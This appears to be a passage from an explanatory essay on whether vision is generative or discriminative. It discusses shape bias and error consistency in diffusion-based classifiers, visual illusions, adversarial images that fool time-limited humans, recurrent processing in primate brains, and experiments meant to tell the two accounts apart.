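The generative classifiers, in the first three rows, have a shape bias close to that of people. But shape bias is a poor predictor of accuracy, because it is calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture. A classifier that named the shape on 38 images out of 100, the texture on 2 and something else on 60 would have a shape bias of 95%. Giving CLIP more descriptions of each class lowered its shape bias by 23 points and raised its accuracy by 16.

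A classifier can have a strong shape bias without a generative objective. Adding noise to a discriminative ResNet-50's training images raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, and Jaini and colleagues think that training on noise leads diffusion models to ignore fine texture. Across the classifiers they compared, shape bias also correlated with accuracy on blurred images (0.59). However, Parti scored 92% without any denoising training, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Captions may also contribute, since two networks trained to caption images had a stronger shape bias than most discriminative models, though a weaker one than the three generative classifiers. Captioning is discriminative in the older sense of the word, because it predicts text from an image.

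Commenters on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* disagree about whether such texture reliance is a general flaw. Wei Dai infers from adversarial examples that networks put too much weight on fine detail and give confident answers even when the detail contradicts the overall shape. Another commenter replies that this is not true of large models and seems specific to convolutional networks, and guesses that small animal brains have similar problems. The 87% shape bias of ViT-22B, a very large discriminative transformer, fits the claim about large models.

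The last column of the table measures whether a classifier and a person make mistakes on the same images. The measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a classifier are each right on 70% of images. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images. If they agree on 71%, κ is (0.71 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.31, the same as Imagen's score.

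Imagen had the highest error consistency of any model tested, although two people agree with each other substantially more. The evidence that generative classifiers in general make errors like people's is weaker. CLIP with 80 descriptions scored higher than Stable Diffusion and Parti, and so did another version of ViT-22B, at 0.28. In a combined ranking of three measures of similarity to people, a version of ViT-22B came first and Imagen second. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, however, the models split clearly into two groups, with the generative models' errors clustering with people's and the discriminative models' errors resembling one another.

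All three generative classifiers roughly matched human accuracy on most of the image sets. They did considerably worse than people on rotated images, and were poor at generating rotated objects on request. Imagen did much worse than people on images that keep only fine detail. The tested version of Imagen worked at 64 by 64 pixels, which removes some detail before classification, but Stable Diffusion worked at 512 by 512 and still had a shape bias of 93%.

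As with accuracy, the difference in training data (about 860 million images for Imagen and 1.3 million for the ResNet-50) could explain the gap in agreement with people. Later benchmark experiments by Li, Kumar and Pathak don't settle this, because they measured accuracy under shift rather than agreement.

### Illusions

Jaini and colleagues also tested generative models on four ambiguous pictures, including the well-known drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The models produced a left-facing duck when prompted to reconstruct the drawing as a duck, and a right-facing rabbit when prompted for a rabbit, which matches how people see the two animals. The models also placed a face in the correct part of a photograph of a rock.

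A text-to-image model tends to draw a duck when asked for one, so the informative part is the duck's position and pose. Even these may be weak evidence about classification. Muse, one of the models that passed this test, performed at about chance as a classifier on ordinary images, though Jaini and colleagues think another way of extracting its answers might work better.

Illusions are also a reason not to treat human vision as a standard of correctness. *Optical illusions are out of distribution errors*, a forum post, argues that the visual cortex makes assumptions when it summarises signals from the eyes, and that each illusion violates one of them. If so, a model that shares an illusion with people may also share a useful assumption, but its output is still wrong.

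*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) objects more broadly to claims that networks resemble human vision, arguing that current deep networks explain almost none of the many psychological findings about how people see. If so, matching people's accuracy, or even their errors, on a set of photographs is only a small part of explaining human vision.

### What people see in 63 milliseconds

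If slow reasoning about causes protects people from misleading images, they should be easier to fool when they have little time. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The researchers gave ten convolutional networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Each pixel value changed by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit for small images. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the object.

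Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupt further processing. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The inverted alteration disturbed the image just as much but hardly affected the networks. The table shows how many people did worse on the altered photographs.

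| Classes | People | Worse than on clean photographs | Worse than on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, so the alterations carried some information about that class and didn't merely make the pictures harder to see.

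Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time helps. Backward and sideways connections in the brain may make people more robust. Or people may remain vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to different alterations from those that fool feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the second explanation some support, because people had up to 0.8 seconds to look.

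A third possibility is that more time protects people by giving them more evidence, without changing how the brain processes the image. This could happen whether their vision is discriminative or generative. Suppose a glimpse of a cat gives log-odds of 1 in favour of "cat", and the alteration subtracts 1.5. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.38. If a longer look gives log-odds of 8, the same alteration leaves the probability at 0.998.

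### Feedforward and recurrent processing

Studies of monkeys and people offer more direct evidence about what happens after the first glimpse. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) review this work in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* Their group includes roughly equal numbers of scientists from each side of the debate.

People can extract rich information from an image shown for 50 milliseconds or less, and can classify some images within 150 to 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth. But about two-thirds of the possible pairs of visual areas in the primate brain are connected, usually in both directions. Harder images also take longer to recognise, and Kar and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with feedback and recurrent connections could explain some of the differences in reaction time.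 In monkeys, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to parts of an object hidden behind another. These responses tend to come slightly later than responses to visible parts, which suggests that the information arrives from neighbouring neurons or higher areas.

Recurrence doesn't imply a generative model, so we can't conclude from it that the first pass is discriminative and the later processing generative. A recurrent network trained only to classify could learn to fill in a hidden edge because this helps it predict the label. A feedforward network can also carry out inference in a generative model, as logistic regression does for two Gaussian classes. According to Peters and colleagues, the models that best match primates' accuracy and reaction times are still discriminative, though often recurrent.

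Peters and colleagues argue that part of the dispute comes from using the same words for two levels of description. One level is the information that a system captures, either p(y|x) alone or the whole joint distribution. The other is how it computes an answer. Like Azeraf and colleagues, they note that whether a system is called generative or discriminative can depend only on how someone built it. Two linear regressions with identical weights, for example, can get different labels because only one was derived from a generative model. By contrast, a system that reaches an answer by combining separate components for the prior and the likelihood is generative at both levels, and someone who could look inside it could find those components.

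### Tests that could tell them apart

Hsu and Griffiths, in *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, found a case in which the two approaches predict different behaviour. Their 24 participants learned to sort vertical lines into category A, with lengths from 110 to 150 pixels, and category B, with lengths from 300 to 600 pixels. The experiment tested how people would classify a line with a length between those ranges.

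A generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each category gives a 200-pixel line a probability above 0.999 of belonging to B. The line is five standard deviations from the mean of A but only 2.4 from the mean of B, whose members vary much more. Logistic regression, trained for long enough, puts the boundary at 225 pixels, midway between the nearest examples of the two categories, so it classifies the line as A.

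Hsu and Griffiths told half the participants that aliens from two tribes were producing the lines as signs, and showed the alien before each sign. They told the rest that a translator was reporting which tribe each sign came from, and showed the sign first. Both groups saw the same examples, but the first group put more of the intermediate lines in B, as the generative model predicts. People can apparently learn the same categories either way, depending on how the task is presented. But the experiment was small. Logistic regression could also represent a boundary like the Gaussian one if it had the squared length as a second feature.

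Peters and colleagues likewise warn that behaviour alone may not reveal how a system works. They find that generative and discriminative accounts can both explain much of the usual evidence. For example, people can recognise an object under a cloth either by inferring how cloth drapes over shapes or by using features general enough to work even when the object is covered. A model that combined the two approaches matched people's judgements of draped objects better than purely discriminative or purely generative models.

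Brain activity in the dark may be more informative. Averaging a correct posterior over all the images an animal normally meets gives back the prior:

p(z) = E_x[p(z|x)]

The variable z stands for the hidden causes of an image, such as the objects in it. If neurons represent the posterior over z in a suitable code, their activity without visual input should match their average activity during normal vision. Recordings from the visual cortex show this match developing after young animals first open their eyes. It is still unknown whether random variation in a discriminative network would produce the same match.

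Peters and colleagues propose that both sides test their models on the same tasks, using computer graphics to generate unlimited realistic scenes. The experimenter would then know the true causes of every image and could introduce a distribution shift while a person, a monkey or a model was still learning. They also recommend using ambiguous images and mental imagery, along with fast recordings from at least two brain areas at once, because different algorithms can reach the same final answer. Before using such methods on brains, researchers could try them on artificial networks built to be discriminative or generative and check whether the methods correctly identify each kind.
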